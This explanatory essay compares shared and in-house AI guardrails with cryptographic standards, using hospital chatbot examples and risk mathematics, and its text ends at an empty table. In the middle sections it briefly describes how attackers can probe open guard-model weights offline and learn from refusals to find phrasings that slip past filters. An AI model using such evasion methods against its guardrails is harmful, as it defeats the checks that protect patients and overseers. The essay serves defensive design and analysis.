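# Whether AI safety mechanisms should be shared standard components or built in-house

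## The parts of an AI safety system and the ways they can be shared

A company that offers an AI chatbot to the public usually adds software around the AI model to check what users type, check the replies, and search the records afterwards for signs of trouble. A component outside the model that checks its inputs, outputs or actions, and can block, change or flag them, is usually called a guardrail. Every deployer (an organisation that puts an AI system into use, whether or not it trained the model) can either adopt guardrails that many others use in the same form or design or train its own. Engineers who protect data with cryptography have faced the same choice for decades.

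A hospital group could buy a language model from an outside company, build a chatbot on it and offer the chatbot to its patients. Real hospital groups have done something similar. In April 2026, Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut launched PatientGPT, a chatbot developed by the clinical AI company K Health (Palmer, 2026, *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role*). PatientGPT answers general medical questions. When patients describe their own symptoms, it switches to an intake mode, asks questions based partly on fixed clinical flowcharts, and then points them to an emergency room, urgent care, a telehealth visit or a family doctor. It also explains lab results in plain language and flags possible drug interactions, according to *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (American Hospital Association, 2026).

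### From the policy to the monitor

The imaginary hospital's safety system starts with a policy, the written rules for what a guardrail should allow and what it should stop. Many of these rules are medical judgments, such as whether the chatbot may name a dose and what must happen when someone mentions chest pain a week after surgery. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a project on mental-health chatbots, clinicians correct, revise and finalise the rules themselves, and a solver (a program that checks logical statements) then verifies how the rules combine. In most earlier work of this kind, clinicians only supplied categories, labels and ratings.

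*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a design for following up patients after they leave hospital. Each patient message goes first to an input check, which sorts it into one of four groups. Messages about chest pain, severe bleeding, a severe allergic reaction or suicidal thoughts go straight to a human clinician, and the language model never handles them. Empty, irrelevant or malicious messages end the session. Routine medical questions go to the chatbot, and questions about bills or appointments go to the office that deals with them. The emergency triggers are hard-coded, so they do not depend on how the language model interprets the message.

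Such a check can use fixed triggers or a guard model, which is a guardrail that uses a trained model to classify text, images or actions as allowed or not. One example is Meta's Llama Guard 4, which can also serve as the output check, examining the chatbot's reply before the patient sees it. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives different instructions for the two jobs. To check a patient's message, the deployer passes the guard model the conversation without the chatbot's answer. To check the answer, the deployer has to pass both the conversation and the answer, because the question supplies the context. For example, "two tablets, twice a day" may be fine for one drug and dangerous for another. The guard model returns "safe", or "unsafe" and the codes of the categories that the text violates.

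A chatbot that can take actions needs a further check. HealthTech (2026) reported that patients can authorise PatientGPT to open their records in Epic, the hospital's record system, and that it can set up appointments. Each of these actions is a tool call, a request from the model to another program. A check on tool use would confirm, for instance, that the requested record belongs to the logged-in patient. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists this as a separate stage, along with checks on retrieved documents and on the course of the conversation, though input and output checks are the most common.

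All of this is recorded in a log. A monitor uses the log to track the system's activity over time and raise alerts, without necessarily blocking anything. It can catch what a check on single messages misses, since OpenAI has observed that signs of risk may be spread across messages or appear within otherwise ordinary conversations. At Hartford, a separate AI agent reviews every PatientGPT conversation around the clock. Monitoring also requires work by people. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health-care quality, advises institutions to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, give frontline staff a way to report one, and compare real performance with the vendor's figures.

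### Thresholds, errors and human review

Many guard models produce a score before a verdict. For Llama Guard 3, an earlier model in Meta's series, the score is the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer, as Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains. The deployer picks a threshold, the score above which an item counts as a violation. Any threshold leaves two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the guardrail lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it stops. ("Harmful" is the customary word even for a message from someone who needs help.) A higher threshold generally means more misses and fewer false alarms.

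How often harmful items turn up matters as much as either rate. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.05 percent of messages to ChatGPT contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A hospital's patients may well send such messages more often, but suppose the share is the same and the chatbot receives 100,000 messages a month. Then 50 of them are messages that the guardrail should catch. With invented but plausible error rates, two thresholds would compare like this:

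| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real cases caught, out of 50 | 45 | 30 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4% | 23% |

At the lower threshold, about 24 of every 25 alarms are false, even though the false alarm rate is only 1 percent, because that rate applies to 99,950 harmless messages. In general, if *p* is the share of harmful items, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]. For even half of the alarms to be real at a 10 percent miss rate, the hospital would need a false alarm rate of about 0.045 percent, or one harmless message in roughly 2,200. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag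 more healthy people than sick ones.

Deployers of busy systems therefore tend to fix a small false alarm rate first and accept the miss rate that comes with it. This works only if the guard model's scores are spread out enough to set a threshold that gives the chosen rate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8 percent of the scores from a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict were at zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, that model kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful items. A guard model that gave only a label had smoother scores, so its threshold could be adjusted.

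Miss rates in health care can be far higher than the 10 percent in the table. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. The tool handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly, but it underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of the emergencies. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. Its crisis messages appeared more often when patients with suicidal thoughts named no method than when they named one. These results are for a whole product rather than a single guardrail, but the errors are of the same kind.

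The last part is human review, which is limited by reviewers' time. In Hartford's pilot, a clinician or other provider monitored every one of about 400 conversations. Palmer reported that after the launch, providers would review a random sample of about 20 a day. At that rate, the imaginary hospital's staff could review about 600 conversations a month, but the lower threshold alone produces more than 1,000 alarms. Other services use more human review. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a chatbot from the company Alan Health and says a physician must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes.

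### What deployers can share

"Using a shared guardrail" can mean several different things, and the hospital could share one of them while keeping the rest to itself.

| What deployers share | Who controls updates | Who sees the deployer's data |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification or list of harms | The body that publishes it; each deployer decides when to follow a new edition | Nobody outside |
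| A code library | The maintainers release versions; the deployer installs them | Nobody outside, unless the deployer connects the library to an outside service |
| Model weights | The developer releases new models; the deployer decides when to replace its copy | Nobody outside, if the deployer runs the model on its own machines |
| A hosted service | The provider | The provider receives every item it checks |
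| A test set | The body that maintains it | The testers see answers to test questions, and no patient conversations |
| Data about known attacks | The members that contribute and the body that runs the exchange | Other members see what the deployer contributes |

The best-known list of harms comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI systems. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out 12 categories, including violent crimes, suicide and self-harm, and specialised advice on health, law, finance and elections. A working group open to anyone agreed on the categories by consensus. Such a list can be built into other components. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on categories based on an MLCommons list, and added one for the abuse of programs that run code. Meta's default description of "specialised advice" prohibits specialised medical advice, so a hospital that used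 it unchanged could block much of what its chatbot is for. Meta lets deployers rewrite the descriptions. *Introducing any-guardrail*, an announcement by the software company Mozilla.ai, reports that one of the biggest complaints about guard models is that they work poorly in a company's own setting, and a list of harms that does not match that setting is one reason. Specifications can also come from within an industry. MedStar Health, an American hospital group, promotes an AI Care Standard for tools that patients use directly.

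A code library provides the software for connecting and running safety checks, but the deployer chooses the checks. *Overview of the NeMo Guardrails Library* describes an open-source package from NVIDIA that deployers run in their own environment and connect to the checks they want, which can be guard models, outside services or their own code. Two hospitals using the same library may therefore have hardly any checks in common. The choice of checks also affects where data goes, because connecting even one outside moderation service can send patients' messages outside the hospital's systems.

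Model weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion of them and fits on a single graphics processor. Meta optimised it for English text and leaves deployers to test it in other languages, which matters to a hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients. Most guard models come with a policy already trained in, although some newer ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take the deployer's own written policy along with the text to classify. A downloaded model can run without sending data elsewhere. *ECHO* (2026) describes a complete health assistant, including guardrails, that can run on consumer hardware and transmit no patient data to outside services. Because the hospital runs its own copy of a downloaded model, the developer's fixes do not reach it until someone there installs them.

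With a hosted service, the deployer sends each item to the provider's computers and gets back a verdict. Mozilla.ai's guide *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail Usage* describes what a deployer can control in one such service. By default, the software calls the latest version of OpenAI's moderation model, so the hospital's filter can change without the hospital deciding to change it. To keep the same behaviour, a deployer can name a dated version instead. It can also make the check stricter by lowering the threshold from its default of 0.5 to 0.1. Raising the threshold does not make the check looser than OpenAI's own standard, because the software still rejects anything OpenAI flags.

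Deployers can share a test without sharing any part of the guardrail. For its AILuminate safety test, MLCommons has published 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 private for official grading, which makes it harder for a developer to train a system on the answers. Each prompt gets a single reply, so the test does not measure what happens over a long conversation with a worried patient. Hospitals will also need their own tests, and outsiders may find the results hard to interpret. When Hartford tried to provoke errors in PatientGPT before launch, the system failed in 8.5 percent of high-risk scenarios, but Hartford's study did not specify what the scenarios were.

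Data about known attacks is the hardest of these for a hospital to get. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, exchange collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum originally restricted the exchange to member firms and has since planned trials with outsiders, beginning with other frontier AI companies. The hospital would benefit only indirectly, if the company that sold it the model used the data to improve its products.

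### Terms from cryptography, and two risks

Cryptographers have their own names for the layers of a system. Suppose the hospital wants to encrypt a scan before storing it. It needs a cipher such as AES, which uses a secret key to scramble data in 16-byte blocks. A cipher is a cryptographic primitive, or basic building block. If the hospital also wants to send the scan to a clinic, the two computers have to agree on a key and verify each other's identity, and the rules for that exchange form a protocol. Few programmers write ciphers or protocols from scratch. Most use a library such as OpenSSL, which is finished code that other programs call through a set of functions known as its API.

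API misuse means calling a sound library in a way that removes its protection. A scan is much longer than one 16-byte block, so the programmer has to choose a mode, which is a method for encrypting many blocks. The ECB mode encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and the outline of an uncompressed picture can remain visible. The GCM mode avoids this but needs a new number, called a nonce, for every encryption. The software research company Galois explains in *Actually, You Are Rolling Your Own Crypto* that repeating a nonce even once can expose the contents and much about the key. Such mistakes are hard to notice because a few blocks of ECB output look random to an observer. Guardrails can be misused in a similar way. If a hospital asks Llama Guard 4 to check its chatbot's replies but leaves out the patients' questions, it is using a working guard model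 against Meta's instructions.

Choosing between shared and in-house components means trading one risk for another. If the hospital writes its own emergency check, the design may be weak without anyone there knowing it, because the engineers test only the phrases they thought of and patients use others. The harm is limited to that hospital's patients. If hundreds of deployers rely on one guard model, a phrasing that gets past it at one of them may get past it at all of them at the same time. When many organisations depend on the same component, or on components with the same weaknesses, this is called a monoculture. Two hospitals that buy guard models from different vendors can still be part of a monoculture if both vendors trained on the same examples.

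## Why public scrutiny made ciphers safe to share, and which reasons hold for guardrails

Experienced programmers tell beginners not to "roll their own crypto" but to use ciphers and libraries that specialists designed and many other people have tried to break. Measurements of deployed software support this advice. The argument behind it is much older than software and relies on features of ciphers that guardrails only partly share.

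### Why outsiders find what designers miss

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six design rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher's design should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Only the key has to stay secret. Every device and manual contains the design, so if security depends on hiding it, a leak forces the owner to invent, test and distribute a new one. A key is a short string of random bits that a computer can replace in a fraction of a second. A 128-bit AES key has 2^128 possible values (about 3.4 × 10^38), so even if an attacker knows everything else about AES, no computer could try them all.

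The principle does not require anyone to publish a design, and governments still keep some of their ciphers secret. The case for publishing is that designers can't reliably judge the strength of their own ciphers. In *Schneier's Law*, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier observes that anyone, expert or amateur, can make a cipher that he cannot break himself. The mistake, according to Schneier, is to treat that failure as evidence that nobody else can break it. Charles Babbage had complained in 1864 that everyone with a slight knowledge of codebreaking believed he could write a cipher nobody else could read. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann invented a scheme he thought was unbreakable, and years later he found it in textbooks as a homework exercise in codebreaking.

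In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier recalls a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day, then broke the client's repaired version in two days. Schneier worries more about designs that pass a first review, because in most cases nobody looks at them again. He trusts a cipher only after it has survived years of attack by good cryptographers, and hardly any company could get that much scrutiny for a cipher of its own. If everyone uses the same cipher, they can all rely on the same years of testing.

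### The contest that produced AES

The US government tried secrecy first. In 1993 it announced SKIPJACK, a classified cipher in a tamper-resistant chip, with a system that let officials with a court order decrypt messages. Smid (2021), who led the AES work at NIST, the US standards institute, describes what followed in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. The government let five outside experts study SKIPJACK, and they found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but few critics changed their minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a security failure in the protocol for recovering keys. Smid wonders whether a larger group of designers would have avoided it. When the government published the cipher in 1998, it looked strong for its 80-bit key, but secrecy had given outsiders no reason to trust it.

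Meanwhile the existing standard, DES, was becoming too easy to break. Its key had only 56 bits, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours by trying keys in turn. NIST had begun looking for a replacement in January 1997. It had no money to pay for outside research, so it held a contest. The winning designers would have the honour of seeing their cipher become the standard, and anyone who broke a candidate would have a publishable result. Each entry had to include a full specification, source code and an analysis of known attacks.

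NIST accepted 15 candidates. In August 1998 their designers presented them to about 200 cryptographers, some of whom proposed attacks on the spot. By the second conference, seven months later, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15. One of the five, MAGENTA, came from Deutsche Telekom, so a large company's resources were no protection. In an informal poll at that conference, 84 people wanted to drop MAGENTA and one wanted to keep it. Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, received 77 votes in favour and one against.

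Attackers could also show partial progress. A cipher of this kind repeats a scrambling step, called a round, many times, and researchers publish attacks on versions with fewer rounds. The cipher's security margin is the gap between the longest version anyone can attack and the full cipher, so everyone could see how close the attackers were getting.

*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) lists 37 papers submitted to the last conference and 136 sets of public comments during the review of the five finalists. The NIST team decided against scoring the finalists with a formula because people could not agree on how to weight the criteria. Whether someone had broken a cipher was a matter of fact, but choosing among the unbroken ones took judgment. NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 and published it as AES in November 2001.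 By 2020, NIST's testing programme had validated more than 5,700 implementations, according to NIST's *AES Development*.

### Two candidates that fell after years of review

A large quantum computer would break the methods that computers now use to agree on keys and sign documents, so NIST called for replacements in December 2016. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) describes how NIST accepted 69 of 82 submissions as candidates, then narrowed them to 26 and then 15.

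NIST said in advance what would count as a break. For general-purpose key agreement, the definition is a game. The attacker sees the public key, an encrypted session key and a string of bits that is equally likely to be that session key or random noise. The attacker may ask for the decryption of any other message, and must then say whether the string is the key or noise. Guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is |Pr[correct] − 1/2|. A scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can get an advantage large enough to matter. For signatures, the attacker may collect valid signatures on any messages it likes, and wins by producing a valid signature on a new message. NIST also set five levels of strength, the lowest of which requires a break to take about as much work as finding a 128-bit AES key.

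Rainbow, proposed in 2005, was one of three finalists for signatures. A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic equations, 64 equations in 96 unknowns for the smallest version in the second round, and forging a signature means solving such equations. The signer can solve them easily because he knows a hidden family of values for which they all equal zero. In 2022, Beullens showed in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* how to find a member of that family. The attacker picks a random vector, which yields 64 linear equations, and uses these to cut the unknowns from 96 to 32. About one vector in 15 leaves a hidden solution among the remaining possibilities. Testing each vector took three and a half hours on a laptop, so the attack took 53 hours on average. Beullens estimated that the slightly larger version in the final round would take about 256 times the effort, or roughly a year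 and a half on the same laptop.

SIKE, a method of key agreement, lasted a little longer. Its underlying scheme dated from 2011, and NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round on 5 July 2022. Each party secretly chooses a map from a public elliptic curve to a new one and publishes the new curve. To let the other party complete the exchange, it also publishes where the map sends certain points. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) used those extra points and a theorem from pure mathematics to recover the secret map. On 30 July 2022, *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), a post on NIST's public forum, relayed the news that the attack broke SIKE's lowest security level in 62 minutes on a single processor core. Two days later, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) showed that the published code could solve Microsoft's $50,000 SIKE challenge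 in under five minutes. Breaking the highest security level took about 20 hours. SIKE's designers accepted the result, and NIST dropped the scheme.

Defenders of open contests can point out that researchers broke both schemes in public before either became a standard. But Rainbow was 17 years old when it was broken, and NIST had thought it among the candidates most likely to be ready soon. Beullens notes that research on attacking Rainbow seemed to have settled down after 2008 and picked up again only when the contest gave people a reason to work on it. A design's age is therefore evidence of its security only if capable people have spent that time trying to break it.

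Cryptographers also learned from the breaks which ideas to keep. *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026) lists nine signature schemes that NIST is still examining. One is UOV, the older and simpler design that Rainbow's inventors extended. Another, SQIsign, uses the same branch of mathematics as SIKE.

Public review helped ciphers so much because several conditions held together. Everyone agreed on what counted as a break, and every user faced the same problem. Users had a small secret they could replace. Attackers could publish results that others could check, and there was enough time for review. Guardrails meet some of these conditions better than others.

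### What "secure" means and what "harmful" means

No comparable definition exists for "harmful". Even the MLCommons list of harms needs rewriting before it suits a hospital. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating in the game, which few other deployers would care about. Traditional guard models do not work from a definition at all. OpenAI explains that they are not given the policy and have to infer it from thousands of examples that people have labelled. Inconsistent labelling therefore makes the classifier's target inconsistent.

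A written policy makes the target clearer, but passing a test based on it doesn't prove that a guardrail is secure. The cryptographic definition of security covers every attacker with feasible computing power, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet. A guardrail's miss rate is an average over a test set, so it can understate how often the guardrail misses inputs chosen by an attacker.

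Ciphers have failure rates too, but much lower ones. BIKE, one of SIKE's rivals in the fourth round, can fail to decrypt a message, and attackers can learn from the failures. Its security proof therefore requires fewer than one failure in 2^128 decryptions. Researchers found weak keys that raised the average failure rate to at least one in 2^117, or about one in 10^35. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) counts this as defeating BIKE's security at that level. Doubts about the failure rate were the main reason NIST chose a competitor.

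By a cryptographer's standard, every guard model is already broken on the day it is released. The imaginary hospital's guardrail, at its stricter setting, misses one harmful item in ten. If *m* is the miss rate and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. When *m* is 10 percent, that chance is 65 percent for ten attempts and about 90 percent for 22. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each refusal, while a hopeless approach may fail every time.

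That standard is too harsh for the many guardrails that have no adversary. A patient who writes about chest pain wants the hospital to notice. Catching nine such messages in ten is much better than catching none, and nobody is looking for messages the guardrail will miss. For guardrails of this kind, a test set of realistic messages is reasonable evidence, and the miss rate is the right measure.

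Some narrow categories have definitions nearly as exact as a cryptographer's. To find known images of child abuse, a filter computes a fingerprint of each picture and compares it with the fingerprints of images that specialists have already judged illegal. Whether an image is on that list doesn't depend on who deploys the filter. Leaked API keys, which are passwords for cloud services, are another case. Many providers issue them in a fixed format, so a simple pattern can find them, and the provider can confirm whether a key is live. If the filter misses one, the provider can cancel it and issue another, the kind of repair Kerckhoffs had in mind. Neither filter catches everything, since an image not yet on the list gets through, and a key split across two messages may too.

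### A component without a key

If an attacker steals a hospital's AES key, the hospital makes a new one, and no other user of AES is affected. If someone finds a phrasing that gets past Llama Guard 4, a hospital that uses it has no equivalent of a key to replace, and other deployers of the model have the same weakness. The hospital can adjust the threshold or wait for Meta to train a new version.

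Anyone can download those weights, so an attacker can search for the phrasing on his own computer, trying a million variants without appearing in any log. He can also use the weights to calculate which changes of wording lower the score fastest. A cipher's designers assume that attackers have a full copy of the design, and they rely on the key for security. Attackers can also get a full copy of an open guard model, but the model has no equivalent of the key.

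A deployer's written policy can do part of that job. A model such as gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input, so two hospitals with identical weights can have filters that behave differently, and either can change its rules without retraining. With an internal version, OpenAI often launches a product under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. But OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that in some launches safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of all the computing power.

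However, a policy is also a poor key because a guess at it only has to be roughly right, whereas an AES key that is wrong by one bit decrypts nothing. An attacker can write his own rules about drug doses and self-harm, find messages that pass them, and expect many of these to pass the hospital's rules too. The hospital cannot prevent this by picking its rules at random, because they have to describe what it wants to stop. Replacing the policy can close a known hole but does little to make the next one harder to find.

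Another response is to build a filter in-house and keep its workings secret, but this protects less than the owner may expect. An attacker can learn something about the filter from every refusal by the live chatbot, and he can practise on an open filter, because a private one trained on the same public examples may well miss the same attacks. Secrecy also keeps out friendly reviewers, and a filter that has passed one internal test is in the same position as the ciphers Schneier worried about.

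Yet secrecy helps protect guardrails in a way that it doesn't protect ciphers. Someone who has intercepted an encrypted file can work on it unobserved for years, but an attacker without a copy of the filter has to test ideas on the deployer's system, where monitoring can detect a run of odd messages and staff can close the account. Kerckhoffs's principle still applies to the design, which should remain effective when outsiders learn how it works. A deployer can follow that principle and still keep the weights private.

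### Publishing attacks, common problems and time

Anyone with a computer could check the SIKE attack within days, and publishing it harmed almost no one because SIKE was only a candidate. Jailbreaks are just as easy to check if the guard model has open weights and a fixed version. With a hosted service, the provider may have changed the model before anyone repeats the test. Publication is also riskier for guardrails, because they are usually already protecting real users, and in a field such as biological weapons the proof that an attack works may itself be dangerous. This is one reason members of the Frontier Model Forum share jailbreaks among themselves. Cryptographers sometimes face the same problem. Smid recalls that NIST feared the National Security Agency would find a classified weakness in an AES candidate, which would have forced NIST to reject the candidate without saying why. In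 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the methods behind weaknesses they had found in cryptography already in use.

A published jailbreak also proves less than a published attack on a cipher. The attack on SIKE broke the whole scheme because it could recover the secret key from any public key. A phrasing that gets past a guard model reveals one weakness, and the developer can add it to the training data without anyone learning how many others remain. Guardrails have no accepted equivalent of a cipher's security margin.

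Guardrails also have to solve different problems for different users. NIST's standards for key agreement serve a wide range of applications, and Alagic and colleagues write that one formal definition of security is enough for general use. But a hospital and a gaming forum need different guardrail policies, and two hospitals with the same policy may still need different thresholds, because their patients write in different languages and send different numbers of urgent messages. So tests at one deployer are weaker evidence of how a guardrail will perform at another.

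Cryptography also loses this advantage when programmers combine ciphers into protocols. Galois points out that engineers often have to adapt a protocol to their own setting, and that even a small change can invalidate the argument for its security. A standards committee designed Bluetooth from fairly standard building blocks, but researchers still find damaging flaws in it every year. A complete guardrail, with its policy, threshold and rules for what happens after an alarm, is more like a protocol than a cipher.

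Time is the hardest condition for guardrails to meet. The AES finalists spent about two years under public attack, and the winner has not changed since 2001, so every failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure. Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023 and the fourth in April 2025. Each new version may fix known weaknesses, but reviewers have to start again on a model that nobody has attacked. Rapid updates are necessary when new jailbreaks appear every month, and they keep any one version from building a record like that of AES. The parts of a guardrail that change slowly, such as a list of harms, a test method or the code that connects the checks, are more likely to get a long review.

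| Condition | Cipher | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact definition of success | A formal game that covers every feasible attacker | Agreement with labels or a policy, measured as error rates; nearly exact for known images and leaked API keys |
| Small, replaceable secret | A random key, which the user can change at once | None in a guard model with a built-in policy; a private written policy is easy to change but also easy to approximate |
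| Attacks that people can publish and check | Yes, and publication does little harm before deployment | Easy to check on open weights of a fixed version; publication may endanger live systems, and one jailbreak does not settle how weak the model is |
| Same problem for every user | Yes for ciphers, much less so for protocols | Varies with policy, language and users; nearly the same for a few narrow categories |
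| Time for scrutiny | Years of attack on an unchanging design | Often months before a new version; longer for lists of harms, test methods and connecting code |

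## Mathematical models of the trade between better components and joint failure

Public review may make a shared filter better than anything one deployer could build, but whatever gets past it can affect every deployer that uses it. How much better the shared filter must be to make up for this depends mostly on how harm grows with the number of deployers affected.

### A hundred deployers and one new attack

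Suppose someone tries a new attack on a hundred deployers. If each deployer runs its own filter, each filter misses the attack with probability 0.10, independently of the others. If all hundred run the same filter, it misses the attack with probability 0.03. On average, the attack succeeds at 10 deployers with separate filters and at 3 with the shared one. But the shared filter either stops the attack everywhere or, with probability 0.03, lets it succeed at all hundred deployers. With separate filters, the chance that the attack succeeds at more than 20 deployers is under one in a thousand.

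If harm is proportional to the number of deployers hit, only the averages matter, and the shared filter does much less expected harm. If harm instead grows with the square of that number, ten simultaneous failures do 100 times the harm of one. For *n* independent in-house filters with miss rate *p*, the expected square is *n*²*p*² + *np*(1 − *p*), which is 100 + 9 = 109 when *n* = 100 and *p* = 0.1. For a shared filter with a 3 percent miss rate, it is 0.03 × 100² = 300. The shared filter does less expected harm only if its miss rate is below 109/10,000, or about 1.1 percent. In general, the break-even rate is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With many deployers this is close to *p*², so the shared filter must miss about as rarely as two independent in-house filters used in sequence.

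By contrast, some harms require only one filter to fail. Once one chatbot has given a person instructions for making a poison, further leaks add little. If a hundred independent filters each miss the request 10% of the time, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99%.

| How harm grows | Expected harm, separate filters | Expected harm, shared filter | Sharing wins if the shared miss rate is below |
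|---|---|---|---|
| One success does all the harm | 0.99997 | 0.03 | 99.997% |
| In proportion to the number hit | 10 | 3 | 10% |
| With the square of the number hit | 109 | 300 | 1.1% |

Many harms from a hospital chatbot are proportional to the number of hospitals affected. A wrong dose hurts a patient just as much whether or not other hospitals made the same mistake. Harm grows faster when the victims depend on one another or on the same limited help. If a faulty filter blocks every message at one hospital, patients can phone or try another hospital, but if it does so at every hospital in a region, the phone lines jam and nobody has spare staff. The square is only a convenient way to represent this faster growth, since real harm may stay proportional until the spare capacity runs out and then jump.

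A bank that spreads its risks is less likely to fail, but if many banks spread them in similar ways, the same losses can bring them down together. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, by Nicholas Beale, David Rand and Martin Nowak, studies a regulator who gives extra weight to avoiding several bank failures at once. The Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) explained that making each bank safer may make the whole system more dangerous.

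Deployers can also split themselves among a few shared filters. Suppose two vendors each sell a filter with a 3 percent miss rate, the filters fail independently, and each serves half the deployers. Expected harm under the square rule falls from 300 to about 155. With three such vendors it is 106, slightly less than with a hundred in-house filters, and the average number of deployers hit is still 3. Bradner (2004) made a similar calculation for operating systems. An organisation with ten vendors that shared no code would have about 10 percent of its machines at risk from one attack, but he thought it nearly impossible to find more than three real alternatives. In the filter example, three vendors are enough to improve slightly on in-house filters, provided that their filters fail independently.

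### Correlated misses and stacked filters

Independence is the weakest assumption in that example. For two filters that check the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate at which both miss:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two filters' miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the filters fail independently. With both miss rates at 0.10, the joint miss rate is 0.01 when *ρ* is 0, 0.064 when *ρ* is 0.6, and 0.10 when *ρ* is 1. Of every 100 attacks that the first filter misses, the second therefore catches 90 when *ρ* is 0, 36 when *ρ* is 0.6, and none when *ρ* is 1. The second filter may still be worth adding when *ρ* is 0.6.

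A low correlation can be misleading when the miss rates differ. If one filter misses 10 percent of attacks and the other misses 2 percent, *ρ* cannot exceed about 0.43, and at that value the weaker filter misses every attack that the stronger one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that the formula applies to filters that see the same input. In a real system the filters often run in sequence, and one that rewrites a prompt changes the next one's input.

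Small correlations between failures matter most when many safety techniques are stacked. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) starts with a technique that fails 1 percent of the time and shows that stacking independent techniques could cut the chance of failure to one in ten billion. Five techniques with that failure rate would be enough. But if one attack in a thousand defeats all five for the same reason, the stack fails at least one time in a thousand, ten million times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Adding a sixth technique with the same weakness would not lower that minimum.

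Correlation also changes the result for the hundred deployers. If the misses of any two in-house filters have correlation *ρ*, expected harm under the square rule is 109 + 891*ρ*, which exceeds the shared filter's 300 when *ρ* is above about 0.21. The in-house filters then have both a worse miss rate and joint failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured correlations slightly above 0.6 for some pairs of safeguards, but they tested each safeguard on prompts written to defeat it, so these correlations are not quite the *ρ* in the formula.

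A deployer can also use both kinds of filter. If each of the hundred deployers puts its own filter behind the shared one, and all the misses are independent, the average number of deployers hit falls to 0.3 and expected harm under the square rule falls to about 3. If instead an attack that gets past the shared filter also gets past each in-house filter half the time, expected harm is about 76, which is still lower than with either kind alone. Using both means running two filters on every message and accepting more false alarms, since two filters that each stop 1 percent of harmless messages can together stop up to 2 percent.

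### How a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off

The losses described so far all come from attacks or faults. But Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even under normal conditions.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and neither knows how good the candidates are. Each firm chooses to rank them with either its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its own list.

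Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0. An evaluator puts the best one first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The errors follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates in the wrong order. (Each such pair divides the probability by 2 for an evaluator and by 2.2 for the algorithm.) The average value of a firm's hire is then:

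| | The other firm uses its evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
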